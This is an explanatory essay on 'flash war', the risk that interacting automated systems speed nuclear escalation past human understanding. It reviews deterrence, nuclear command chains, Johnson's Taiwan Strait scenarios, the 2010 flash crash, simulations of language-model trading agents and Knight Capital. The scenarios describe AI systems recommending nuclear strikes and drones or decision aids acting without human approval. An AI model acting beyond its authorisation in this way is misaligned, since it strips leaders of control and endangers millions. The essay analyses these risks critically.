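# Flash war: how interacting automated systems could drive nuclear escalation faster than leaders can understand it

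## Nuclear deterrence, escalation and the idea of a flash war

A flash war is escalation driven by automated systems that react to each other faster than people can follow or intervene. The name comes from the stock market's flash crashes, in which trading programs drive prices down within minutes. In the nuclear version, two nuclear-armed states would go from a crisis to using nuclear weapons within hours. Leaders may approve every step themselves, on advice they have neither the time nor the means to check, so this could happen even if no machine has the authority to launch. No such war has occurred. The argument that one could happen builds on older ideas about how nuclear weapons prevent wars and how wars escalate.

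### Deterrence and the fear of striking second

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by ensuring that the attacker would suffer unacceptable consequences, as Cortino and Murphy explain in *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (2026). The usual theory, called rational-actor deterrence, assumes that leaders compare the expected harms and benefits of attacking and conclude that the harms would be greater.

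The threat of retaliation depends on the victim's ability to carry it out after a nuclear attack. Strategists call this ability a second-strike capability, and it requires enough weapons and command systems to survive the attack. The United States spreads its nuclear weapons across silo-based missiles, submarine-based missiles and bombers partly for this reason. An attacker can try to weaken or destroy this capability with counterforce strikes, which target weapons and command systems rather than cities.

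Crisis stability means that neither side gains by striking first, even when it fears that war is coming. Suppose a leader puts the probability of an imminent enemy attack at p. Let S be the country's losses if the enemy strikes first, and F its losses, including those from retaliation, if it strikes first itself. If waiting does no harm when no attack comes, the expected loss from waiting is p × S, and a leader who wants to minimise losses strikes first only if p is greater than F/S. When both sides have a secure second-strike capability, F is nearly as large as S. If F is 90 and S is 100, the leader must be more than 90% sure of an attack before striking first makes sense. If the leader believes new counterforce weapons could disarm the enemy and reduce F to 40, a probability just over 40% is enough. A crisis can therefore become unstable through weapons that lower F/S or through information,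 true or false, that raises p.

The quality of that information matters even more under launch on warning, in which a state retaliates after its sensors report incoming missiles but before they land. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, explained the temptation in an interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours. He said that the United States and Russia have both built forces that ought to survive a first strike, but that a large one would still badly weaken the victim, and missiles cannot be launched from destroyed silos. An intercontinental missile takes less than thirty minutes to arrive. Once mechanical and administrative steps are accounted for, analysts estimate that a US president would have under ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide, according to the Congressional Research Service's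 *Defense Primer* (2021). During the Cold War, American planners wanted the option because they thought it strengthened deterrence by denying the Soviet Union any hope of winning with a sudden massive blow. The risk was that the United States might retaliate before any explosion had confirmed the warning.

### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) is the set of sensors, communications, people and procedures a state uses to detect an attack, decide what to do and send its nuclear orders. The American version is the best documented. By some estimates it consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, which the armed services added piece by piece over decades.

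Missile warning begins with infrared satellites, which detect the heat of a rocket engine within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile through the middle of its flight.

The next step is to assess whether an attack is under way and who the target is. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes a rule called dual phenomenology, which calls for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared and radar. A flaw that causes a false signal in a satellite's infrared sensor should have no effect on a radar thousands of miles away.

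If the signal looks real or unusual, officials connect the president to an emergency conference of senior advisers, among them the defense secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military officer. These advisers present the details of the possible attack and their assessment of it. According to the Congressional Research Service (2024), the head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, then explains the options. The Pentagon prepares these options in advance, so a president under pressure chooses among existing plans.

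The president alone decides whether to launch. Advisers may counsel the president, but they must transmit the order and carry it out. Brookings (2020) describes how the order is sent. A military aide keeps the "football", a case with communication tools and a codebook, close to the president at all times. The president confirms his or her identity with codes from a card called the "biscuit" and transmits the launch order. Command posts relay it as an emergency action message to crews in missile silos, submarines and bombers, who then launch the weapons. Aircraft are ready to relay the message if the ground stations are destroyed.

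The whole chain must ensure that the weapons always work when the president gives a valid order and never go off without one. These demands conflict because a safeguard against unauthorised launch tends to make an authorised launch harder too. Cortino and Murphy also warn that the functions of NC3, though distinct on paper, blur together in a crisis, when leaders and operators have little time and are trying to reconcile conflicting inputs.

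Machines can enter this chain as decision-support systems, which assess a situation and recommend actions to a person who decides, or as autonomous systems, which select and carry out actions without a person approving each one. Scharre drew a related distinction in CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015). With a human "in the loop", the machine waits for a person to act before it continues, while with a human "on the loop", it continues without waiting, but a person can watch and step in. In either position, the person may not understand what the machine has done. People tend to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists call automation bias, so even a president who is in the loop can approve a strike based on a mistaken assessment.

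### How wars climb

The RAND Corporation has defined escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. Because the threshold depends on each participant's judgment, the two sides may place it differently.

The American strategist Herman Kahn pictured escalation as a ladder with 44 rungs, running from manoeuvring short of a crisis to what he called "spasm or insensate war", an all-out nuclear exchange. Firebreaks, psychological barriers that make leaders hesitate, separate some of the rungs, and the widest lies between conventional and nuclear weapons. *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (Johnson, 2021) lists several of the ladder's known faults. States can skip rungs or climb down, and the two sides can believe they are on different ones. Conflicts also spread into new places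 and domains, such as space or computer networks. Analysts at HCSS, a research centre in The Hague, add that escalation tends to feed itself, whatever set it off, because not losing becomes a goal in its own right once a crisis has begun. The ladder is still used mainly because it makes people consider where each side thinks it stands.

Strategists classify escalation by intent. Deliberate escalation is a choice to cross a threshold for some gain. For example, a state about to lose a conventional war might fire a single nuclear weapon to frighten its enemy into stopping. Accidental escalation results from an act that nobody with authority intended, as when a software fault launches a missile into a neighbour's territory.

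Inadvertent escalation occurs when one side acts deliberately but doesn't expect the other to find the act escalatory. It is harder to guard against because it can happen even when everyone is doing their job. Suppose a state hacks into an enemy's military network to learn about troop movements, and the same network carries nuclear orders. The hackers think they are only spying, but an enemy who finds them there may conclude that someone is preparing to cut off its ability to retaliate. Such misreadings are much easier to make when nuclear and conventional forces share networks, sensors, bases or missiles, which is called entanglement.

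Towards the end of the Cold War, the political scientist Barry Posen developed the concept of inadvertent escalation and traced it to three causes, none of which requires an irrational leader or a malfunctioning machine. The first is the security dilemma, in which measures a state takes to defend itself make its rivals less secure, so they respond in kind. The second is the fog of war, the confusion and missing information in any real conflict. The third is offensive doctrine, because armed forces that plan to win by attacking early and deep will threaten things vital to the enemy.

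Real cases would not fit neatly into these categories. Johnson gives the example of a third party that attacks a state's nuclear command network while posing as that state's rival. The victim mistakes the intrusion for the prelude to a first strike and retaliates against the wrong country. A war between two states that a third party sets off is called a catalytic war. The third party may provoke it deliberately or by mistake, but the victim responds deliberately, based on a false belief about who attacked and why.

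### From flash crash to flash war

Scharre brought the idea of a flash war to a wide audience in September 2018 with *A Million Mistakes a Second*, published in Foreign Policy. He observed that trading algorithms make decisions in microseconds, and that their speed has produced sudden crashes such as the one of May 2010. Regulators responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading in a stock when its price moves too quickly, but battlefields have no such mechanism. He also titled a part of his book of the same year, *Army of None*, "Flash War". Arms Control Association's *Stopping ‘Killer Robots’* also cites trading algorithms as a cautionary tale, and adds that testing offers limited comfort because nobody can rehearse how two adversaries' systems will interact.

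Scharre was thinking mainly of autonomous weapons, and of a distant danger that humans would be too slow to take part in the fighting. Warships have had automatic modes for shooting down incoming missiles since at least the 1980s, because a crew cannot react in time. He told 80,000 Hours that this limited use of machine control might grow over several decades until swarms of drones fight along an entire front and people can only adjust the general guidance, like a coach on the sidelines.

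James Johnson, a political scientist at the University of Aberdeen, applied the term to nuclear strategy and changed its meaning. His book *AI and the Bomb* (2023) opens with an imagined flash war between China and the United States that turns nuclear in under two hours, and no survivor can explain exactly what happened. According to the review in Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023), the book's central thesis is that leaders could lose control of a crisis even if they keep AI out of the launch decision. AI and other technologies in neighbouring or seemingly unrelated systems may combine in unforeseen ways and "render nuclear escalation incomprehensible to the humans in (or on) the loop". In Johnson's version, people still make decisions, but they misunderstand the situation, which machines have partly created.

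Speed and incomprehension are separate problems, and fixing one may not fix the other. An extra hour would help a rushed leader, but much less so if every source available in that hour relied on the same corrupted data. Johnson connects the two problems, arguing that faster systems leave less room to calm a crisis, and that AI adds new rungs to Kahn's escalation ladder and new shortcuts between them, making it harder for each side to tell which rung the other is on.

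Johnson uses "AI" as shorthand for a much wider set of technologies, including cyber operations, space systems, GPS, 3D printing and nuclear technology itself. This suits his argument because he is interested in how technologies combine, but it also makes the argument harder to test. If a hacked satellite link misleads a commander, machine learning may have played no part, and better or worse AI models would change little. Some of the risks he describes would exist without any recent progress in AI.

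### Military AI in 2026

Automation has been part of nuclear operations since the 1950s, when an American air-defence system called SAGE linked command centres through one of the first computer networks. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's early-warning systems as semi-automated: they detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret their reports.

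Newer forms of AI have so far spread more slowly in nuclear forces than in the rest of the military. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that at the Pentagon, nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continues, for instance on the cybersecurity of command networks. The Air Force also wants AI to help maintain its ageing Minuteman III missiles. Their records sit in some 60 disconnected systems, according to TechRadar's *Why the US Air Force wants AI*.

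Militaries have gone much further in using AI for conventional targeting. The Pentagon used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the 2026 war against Iran, and Agahi writes that it greatly shortened targeting time. She treats the 28 February strike on an elementary school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children, as a warning about relying on AI-generated assessments without verifying the underlying intelligence. The speed of targeting affects how much people could check, though it does not by itself show that software caused the error. In June, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (Tucker, 2026) reported on a tool built from AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and on continuing worries about how to govern them. But in November, *Where AI is — and isn’t — accelerating military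 missions today* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that early results in some military uses have fallen short of the hype.

Official American policy keeps a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, said that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". Accelerating decisions fits the policy less easily than enabling them, because a faster recommendation gives a leader more time only if nobody uses the time saved to demand a faster answer.

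The conventional and nuclear uses come closest in missile warning. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's technology-buying office, invited companies to build software that would fuse radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified reports into one picture of space and missile threats. Its request, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, sets a limit of five seconds between the arrival of data and its display, with two seconds as the goal. The unit also asked for transparent reasoning, confidence scores, displays that people can read, and direct machine-to-machine links to drive automated command-and-control workflows. The request doesn't mention nuclear launch decisions, and Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, presented it as an aid to missile defence. But some of the radars that serve American missile defence also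 belong to nuclear command and control, so software that the Pentagon buys for missile defence could shape what officials believe when they make nuclear decisions.

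## The Taiwan Strait scenario, minute by minute

Johnson first described his flash war in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022), as a few paragraphs of fiction. In the story, 85 minutes pass between a collision at sea and a machine's recommendation to use nuclear weapons. Neither side deploys a fully autonomous weapon, and human leaders authorise the decisive steps.

### From a collision to a nuclear exchange

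In Johnson's scenario, China and the United States both use AI by 2025 to gather intelligence, watch for attacks and suggest tactical responses. China is rehearsing a blockade of Taiwan, and leaders in both countries want to deploy the newest AI immediately. The United States fields a prototype, the Strategic Prediction & Recommendation System (SPRS), before testing is finished. SPRS is meant to support decisions in "non-lethal" areas such as logistics, cyber operations and energy management. China, afraid of falling behind, fields a similar tool, the Strategic & Intelligence Advisory System (SIAS).

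At 06:30 a Taiwanese coast guard boat collides with and sinks an uncrewed Chinese vessel spying inside Taiwan's territorial waters. White House officials and congressional staff had visited Taipei the day before. By 06:50 bots, deepfakes and false-flag operations (acts staged to look like someone else's) have pushed events past a threshold Beijing had set in advance, and Beijing can no longer contain them.

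By 07:15 hackers are attacking American and Taiwanese military networks. Chinese anti-satellite weapons are manoeuvring defensively, the Chinese army's automated logistics are starting up, and truck-mounted launchers for nuclear missiles are moving. Johnson does not say who ordered the launchers out. From 07:20 both governments act on advice from their automated systems.

| Time | What the machine had to go on | What it advised | Who decided | What the other side saw |
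|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07:20–07:25 | The hacking, satellite manoeuvres, logistics activity and launcher movements | SPRS: a higher state of readiness and a powerful show of force | The White House authorises an autonomous bomber to fly over the Strait | A strategic bomber, and busier American military communications |
| 07:35–07:40 | More traffic between US Indo-Pacific Command and the Pentagon | SIAS: a warning that the United States may strike first | Nobody yet | Nothing that Johnson mentions |
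| 07:45–07:50 | The same traffic and the raised threat level | SIAS: a limited conventional strike on American forces in the Pacific, including Guam | Chinese military leaders authorise it | Signs of an imminent attack |
| 07:55 | Those signs | SPRS: an immediate limited nuclear strike to make Beijing call off its attack | Leaders in Washington, in a scene Johnson leaves out | A nuclear attack |

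The exchange kills millions of people and injures tens of millions before the two governments agree to stop. Afterwards, neither government can work out what caused the war. The designers of SPRS and SIAS can't fully explain the machines' reasoning, and nobody kept logs that investigators could use to replay it.

SIAS's alarm at 07:35 is based on weak evidence. Sending a bomber over the Strait would produce more messages between the regional command and the Pentagon, so SIAS may be misclassifying a side effect of the American show of force as preparation for an attack.

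The pace is also odd, because each government takes five minutes to accept its machine's advice even though no missile is in the air to set a deadline. At 07:25 the White House is responding only to ambiguous movements, and at 07:55 to a conventional attack that has not begun. The Chinese leaders have a better reason to hurry because they fear a disarming strike, but that fear comes largely from SIAS.

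Johnson dates the nuclear exchange to 12 December 2025 and the collision to 14 June, though both should happen on the same morning. December fits the plot better, since the two governments adopt their new systems late in the year. He also gives Taiwan's president Tsai Ing-wen a third term, although the constitution allows only two in a row. These mistakes are harmless, but the missing scene at 07:55 is a more serious problem. The opening says that political leaders authorised the nuclear exchange, yet the timeline goes straight from the machine's recommendation to the dead, without explaining why a president agreed.

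### What the plot depends on

Johnson's scenario doesn't require the AI to be brilliant or malicious. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, likewise argue that current AI could speed up escalation and overwhelm decision-makers with information. But Johnson's scenario does require several other things to go wrong at once.

The scenario requires both governments to field their systems before they finish testing them. Johnson gives them a believable motive, because each fears the other will gain an advantage by moving first. A nuclear strike recommendation from a logistics and energy management tool is harder to explain, since somebody would have had to give SPRS access to nuclear options and a place in the president's emergency conference. *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare* (Johnson, 2024) retells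 the story and lists its assumptions, including that both countries have put AI for strategic decisions into their nuclear command networks. That would explain the ending, but Johnson still describes SPRS as a tool for non-lethal work.

Nobody in Washington or Beijing contacts the other side before the nuclear strikes. Yet the two governments agree on a ceasefire soon afterwards, so some means of communication must have survived. The scenario makes sense only if they don't use it earlier, or don't believe what they hear. It is unclear whether a dedicated line would help, but The Jerusalem Post's *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis* reports proposals for a hotline for incidents involving autonomous AI.

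The missing logs play no part in starting the war, but Johnson's claim that nobody can understand it afterwards depends on them. He attributes their absence to time pressure, encryption and privacy rules. Yet his timeline shows roughly what each machine was responding to and what it recommended. It leaves out only how the software weighed the evidence. A real inquiry would also have the leaders' recollections and the ordinary records of two military headquarters, so it is hard to believe the leaders would be completely baffled.

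### Where the crisis could have ended

Beijing had the easiest way to avoid escalating. The sunken vessel had no crew, so at 06:50 Beijing could have protested and demanded compensation. It could also have kept its nuclear launchers where they were. Their movement is the only specifically nuclear signal among the events SPRS assesses at 07:20. Without it, the other events look much more like an ordinary crisis.

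At 07:25 the White House could have asked Beijing about the launchers, or chosen a show of force less alarming than a strategic bomber. At 07:50 the Chinese leaders could have asked what evidence of an attack they had besides busy communications, which are normal in any crisis.

Even at 07:55 the president had alternatives. American forces could have defended Guam or responded with conventional weapons, and submarines would still have been able to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Rejecting the machine's recommendation would have kept the United States from starting a nuclear war, though the fighting might have continued.

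Johnson concedes much of this in a footnote to the 2024 version, which says that American or Chinese commanders could delay long enough to deliberate and avert the disaster. The nuclear ending therefore depends on people accepting bad advice several times in a row, as well as on the speed of the machines. Johnson attributes this to the leaders' fear and, on the Chinese side, their growing reliance on SIAS. That reliance is a form of automation bias, and how strong it would be in a real crisis is a question for psychology that can't be answered from the story.

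### Other versions of the war

The 2024 version moves the crisis to 2030 and replaces Tsai with her successor, Lai Ching-te. It keeps the minute-by-minute sequence and the mismatch between June and December.

Johnson changed the scenario much more in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2025), a policy note for an international commission on military AI. The "2030 flash war" now lasts 48 hours, and Taiwan's AI replaces the American system. After the collision, China's system recommends sending drones to watch the Taiwanese navy and mobilising missile defences. Taiwan's system classifies these moves as aggressive and automatically deploys coastal missile batteries. The crisis ends in a "limited nuclear exchange", even though Taiwan has no nuclear weapons. Presumably the United States joins in, but Johnson doesn't describe how.

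The longer timescale also weakens the argument that escalation would move too fast for leaders to understand. In two days, officials could hold many calls and meetings and check much of the intelligence by hand. Johnson says the operators are overwhelmed and diplomacy is sidelined because the systems favour a rapid response. For that to last 48 hours, leaders would have to keep choosing to match the systems' pace.

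His other scenario, "Operation Island Freedom", begins with a deliberate Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The European Leadership Network published the original in April 2023. In it, a swarm of Chinese drones loses contact with its commanders and attacks an American aircraft carrier without human approval. The Pentagon responds with a limited conventional strike on a naval base on Hainan Island that houses China's nuclear-armed submarines. Beijing concludes that the Americans are trying to destroy its sea-based deterrent. It attacks American bases in Japan and Guam and sets off a nuclear weapon high above the ocean near Hawaii to disable electronics. Each government thinks its own action is restrained, but neither can convey this to the other.

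In the 2025 note, an American ship's AI system fires first, destroying several drones in a Chinese reconnaissance swarm that it misclassifies as an attack. China's AI then recommends a nuclear demonstration, which goes ahead "before human operators fully comprehend the situation". In the 2022 Taiwan Strait timeline, by contrast, leaders have the authority to refuse and don't use it. A firm rule that people must approve every nuclear launch would directly address the 2025 ending but wouldn't change the 2022 one, because leaders already approve those launches.

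The Future of Life Institute's *Artificial Escalation*, a 2023 short film with a detailed written backstory, combines the two dangers. It takes place in October 2032, after China has given up its policy of never using nuclear weapons first and adopted launch on warning. The United States has a decision-support system called TLDR, which was trained on simulations and expert advice until it could give advice similar to the experts' much faster. China has a comparable system.

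The crisis begins when a Chinese drone malfunctions and strays into Taiwan's airspace, where Taiwanese forces shoot it down. China responds by testing an AI hacking tool on Taiwan's military network. Nobody in Beijing realises that this network connects to American nuclear command systems, and the tool gets into them through a fax machine in Nebraska. Then, in 24 seconds, monitoring systems on both sides set off a series of reactions. TLDR raises the readiness of American missile defences without human approval, and a Chinese system starts moving missiles. Chinese commanders are soon trying to find out why their own forces are mobilising.

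People approve some of the worst steps that follow. Chinese operators accept a recommendation to move underwater drones closer to American submarines, and one drone blows itself up to avoid a decoy torpedo, sinking the USS *Nebraska*. The American president approves a cyberattack that disables 176 Chinese warheads. Taiwan fires 34 conventional cruise missiles of a type that can also carry nuclear warheads. China mistakes them for part of an American first strike and launches 93 minutes after the drone went off course.

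The film's war is far larger than Johnson's. In the backstory, 1,023 nuclear warheads reach their targets and the resulting famine leaves nearly 8 billion people to starve. On the film's web page, the Future of Life Institute gives a lower figure, saying a nuclear winter could kill two in three people on Earth.

The institute made the film to influence policy. Its co-founder, the physicist Max Tegmark, told TIME that the film was meant to show AI driving escalation faster than people can assess events, signal their intentions and calm the crisis. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *‘Artificial Escalation’* (2023), an opinion article published alongside the film on the eve of a UN Security Council meeting, called for hard limits on AI in nuclear command. It argued that the most realistic way for people to lose control of AI is to hand control over willingly while believing they still have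 it.

### What fiction can establish

Johnson defends his use of fiction by arguing that there are few real cases to study. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and no two nuclear powers have used AI in a war against each other. Statistical forecasts depend on past conflicts, so they have trouble with new technology. A scenario can combine current trends with imagination, as long as the technology exists or is in development and the chain of causes makes sense. He says he aims to test assumptions and prepare officials for surprises, not to predict events. He admits that such scenarios rest on hypotheses nobody can falsify and can be contrived.

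Johnson's stories become a problem when he uses them to decide between theories. The 2024 article concerns the stability–instability paradox, the idea that when nuclear weapons make all-out war too dangerous, states feel freer to start small ones. On the "red-line" reading of the paradox, the risk that these small conflicts will turn nuclear is negligible, while on the "brinkmanship" reading they always carry a risk that nobody can remove. Johnson concludes that his scenarios support the brinkmanship reading.

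But he wrote the scenarios. If he had let the White House ignore SPRS at 07:20, the crisis might have died down, and the story would have supported the red-line reading equally well. The two readings differ on how large the risk is. One coherent path to nuclear war can refute the claim that no such path exists, but it can't measure the risk.

A detailed story can also seem more likely than it is. Suppose a path to nuclear war has eight steps, each with a 70% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened. The chance of completing the whole path is 0.7 to the eighth power, or about 6%. Each added detail makes the story more vivid but lowers the chance that events will follow it exactly. The overall danger could still be large, because many other paths could lead to nuclear war. Estimating that danger would require knowing how many paths there are and how often leaders refuse to go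 along with escalation, and neither number can come from a story.

The different versions also don't confirm one another, because they share a source. Johnson adapted the later ones from his own earlier work, and the notes to the film's backstory cite a paper he wrote on AI and deterrence.

Singer (2026) writes in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* that these stories require a leader who either asks a machine for advice about a nuclear strike or has already handed it the decision. He argues that politicians are far too sure of their own judgment to do either. Singer and August Cole have themselves written a novel about a war between the United States and China, *Ghost Fleet*, and they coined the term "fictional intelligence" for stories grounded in research.

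Singer cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which involved nuclear decisions. Published requests wouldn't reveal a secret programme, but they are better evidence of what the military wants than an invented system like SIAS. Johnson partly agrees. In the same 2022 article that presents the flash war scenario, he judged that AI was unlikely to materially affect nuclear command and control, and Singer quotes a nearly identical sentence to support his own case.

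Singer's objection applies most strongly to the last step, in which SPRS recommends a nuclear strike. It applies much less to the bomber flight and the attack on Guam, because he accepts that militaries are quickly adopting AI for conventional operations like these. Even without the nuclear recommendation, the president would still face a Chinese attack that machine advice on both sides had helped cause. Singer also accepts that shorter decision times make a flash war more likely, though he is thinking mainly of hypersonic missiles that manoeuvre around sensors.

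Fiction can shape policy whether or not it is good evidence. Johnson notes that American think tanks used *Ghost Fleet* to argue for a faster military shift towards Asia. Jacobsen, in *The Uses and Limits of Speculative Fiction*, reviewed it with two later novels about a war with China to consider how far such books should guide strategists. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complained that imaginary doomsdays were distracting the technology world from a real one that had flared up between nuclear powers.

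Johnson would also use realistic war stories, along with historical data, to train machine-learning systems. The Bulletin article lists the lack of real training data as a danger of putting AI into nuclear command, since developers would have to invent what they don't know about an adversary. A system trained on stories like Johnson's could learn to expect a collision at sea to lead to nuclear war because the writer chose that ending.

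## How automated systems that react to each other run out of control

The machines in Johnson's story are fictional, but real automated systems have reacted to one another until nearly everyone involved was worse off. The best-documented case is the stock market's flash crash of 6 May 2010. By following their instructions, trading programs together caused a collapse that none of their owners had chosen.

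### The crash of 6 May 2010

Two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated the crash and released their findings that September in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the regulators' account at length and adds its own analysis of trading in the E-mini, the futures contract where the fall began. The E-mini's value follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies.

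At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program set to target 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the sale went.

Trading volume is a poor guide to how much selling a market can absorb. Traders who buy contracts and quickly resell them raise the volume without adding lasting demand. During the crash and recovery, volume per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day. A program that sells 9% of the volume sells faster as volume rises, so at that level it would sell nearly eight times as many contracts per minute.

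The early buyers included high-frequency traders, whose programs trade very fast and hold little at any moment, and arbitrageurs, who profit from price gaps between markets. The arbitrageurs bought E-minis and sold the matching shares or funds, which spread the selling from the futures market to the stock market. The high-frequency traders soon had all they were willing to hold. As a group they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, according to Kirilenko and colleagues, and the slower market makers never held more than 1,500. Shortly before the bottom, the high-frequency traders sold about 2,000 of the contracts they had bought, and prices fell further.

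By 2:45:28 the remaining buy orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. The E-mini had lost more than 5% in thirteen minutes. (Accounts that put the fall at about 9% include losses from earlier in the day.) At that moment an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trade could go through until the exchange reopened with an auction. Prices then steadied, and by 3:08 the E-mini was nearly back where it had started. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credited the pause with giving buyers time to return. The timing supports that explanation, though the company had an interest in praising the safeguard.

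Individual shares took longer to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities were made at least 60% above or below their 2:40 prices. Some came from stop-loss orders, which are instructions to sell once a price falls to a set level. These orders reached the market when hardly anyone was buying.

High-frequency traders received much of the public blame. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders' buying and selling had the same relationship to price movements during the crash as on the three previous days. An earlier version of the paper, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues' *The Flash Crash* (2010), concluded that the traders hadn't caused the crash but had made it worse. They habitually bought or sold the last few contracts available at the best price, just before the price moved. In a calm market this only speeds up small changes, but in a falling one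 it adds to the fall. The two findings are compatible because the same strategy can become harmful when conditions change, so anyone testing these programs on an ordinary day would have seen nothing wrong.

### A simple model of escalation

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates why some exchanges die out and others grow. Suppose two sides take turns, and each reply is g times as intense as the move it answers. After n replies, the intensity is gⁿ times that of the opening move. If g is 0.8, the tenth reply is only about a tenth as intense as the opening move. If g is 1.2, each reply is only 20% stronger than the last, but the intensity passes a hundred times its starting level after 26 replies.

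If a hundredfold rise marks the point of danger, the two sides reach it in 26 hours at one move an hour, and in under five minutes at one move every ten seconds. Whether the exchange grows depends only on g, but its speed affects whether people have time to step in. Within 26 hours, officials could notice the pattern, telephone the other government and order their own forces to stop, whereas five minutes might not be enough even to agree on what was happening.

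The model leaves out the chance for tempers and suspicions to cool between moves. An intelligence officer may find out that a radar contact was a fishing boat, or an ambassador may deliver an explanation. Suppose a move's power to provoke halves with each hour before the reply. The speed of replies then affects whether the exchange grows at all, as well as the time available.

| Time between moves | Time to a hundredfold rise if nothing fades | Time to a hundredfold rise if half fades each hour |
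|---|---|---|
| One hour | 26 hours | Never: each reply is weaker than the last |
| Ten minutes | 4 hours 20 minutes | 11 hours 30 minutes |
| Ten seconds | 4 minutes 20 seconds | 4 minutes 20 seconds |

With these numbers, the exchange dies out if the sides wait more than about sixteen minutes between moves. If faster systems shortened the wait below that, the same crisis would grow, even if each reply were no harsher than before.

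### Crashes among AI trading agents

Recent simulations of AI trading show a similar effect. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) studied agents that ask a language model whether to buy or sell. They first tested three models, one each from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google, on 108 market situations. Half of these included a fake headline about an official investigation into the company's accounts. With the headline, the OpenAI model sold in 77% of cases and the other two sold every time, and they nearly always sold everything they had.

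Wang and Saxena then built a simulated market for one stock and added up to 800 agents that made the same choices as these models. Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. Without the agents, the fake headline lowered the price by 0.1%. When the agents followed the DeepSeek model's choices, the price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 agents, 92% of runs with 200, and every run with 300 or more. The agents all sold within the same four minutes, faster than bargain-hunting investors could buy.

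The market could also crash without any fake news. A large sale that would have lowered the price by 2.6% on its own led to a fall of at least 5% in 94% of runs with 300 DeepSeek agents, because these agents tended to sell when they were already losing money. OpenAI agents with the same standard instructions didn't react to price changes alone and didn't make this kind of shock worse. But when Wang and Saxena gave the agents a mix of five investor personalities, including a momentum trader who sells when prices fall, 400 OpenAI agents turned the same sale into a crash in every run. In the simple model's terms, an agent's g depended on its instructions as well as its language model.

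Faster decisions made the falls deeper. A bigger shock, about the size of the 2010 crash, lowered the price by 9.2% without any agents and by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents. When those agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes, the price fell by 35.9%. Bargain-hunters in this market have the same role as cooling in the model, and faster selling gave them less time to buy between waves of sales.

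Some protective measures made price shocks much worse. When Wang and Saxena gave the agents a stop-loss that sold their shares after a 3% loss, the price fell by more than half after 400 of 450 shocks. Every round of selling lowered the price enough to trigger more agents' stop-losses. A rule that made agents stop trading after the same loss, without selling their shares, kept them from deepening the larger shock. A military precaution can worsen a crisis in the same way as the stop-loss if the enemy can see it. Moving missile launchers out of their bases protects them, but in Johnson's scenario it is also one of the signals that lead SPRS to recommend a show of force.

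These results come from a market that Wang and Saxena designed, about as deep as that of a thinly traded stock, so they don't show how often such crashes would happen in reality. The outcome also depended on timing. When each agent worked to its own schedule, making decisions one to ten minutes apart, 400 agents caused a crash after the headline in only 13% of runs, while 600 caused one in 97%. The basic result held in a more realistic test, in which the OpenAI model made a fresh decision for each agent as prices moved. With 200 agents, the market crashed in nine runs out of ten, the same as when the agents followed choices that Wang and Saxena had recorded earlier.

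### When people try to step in

Time to intervene helps only if people know what to do. The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012, although its staff had 45 minutes to stop the losses and full authority over the software causing them. The failure, described in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), began inside a single firm, so it is closer to accidental escalation than to a spiral between rivals.

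Knight had written new code for a trading programme that the New York Stock Exchange was starting that morning. A technician failed to copy it to one of eight servers, which still held old code that the firm had stopped using in 2003. Knight had reused the software switch that once turned on the old code, so the new orders activated the old code on the eighth server. The old code had counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete. In 2005 Knight had moved the counting function elsewhere without retesting the code, so it now kept trading after orders were complete. Knight's system made 4 million trades while handling 212 customer orders.

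An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw unusual positions building up at the opening, but their monitoring tool didn't show the firm's limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Technicians searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code there too.

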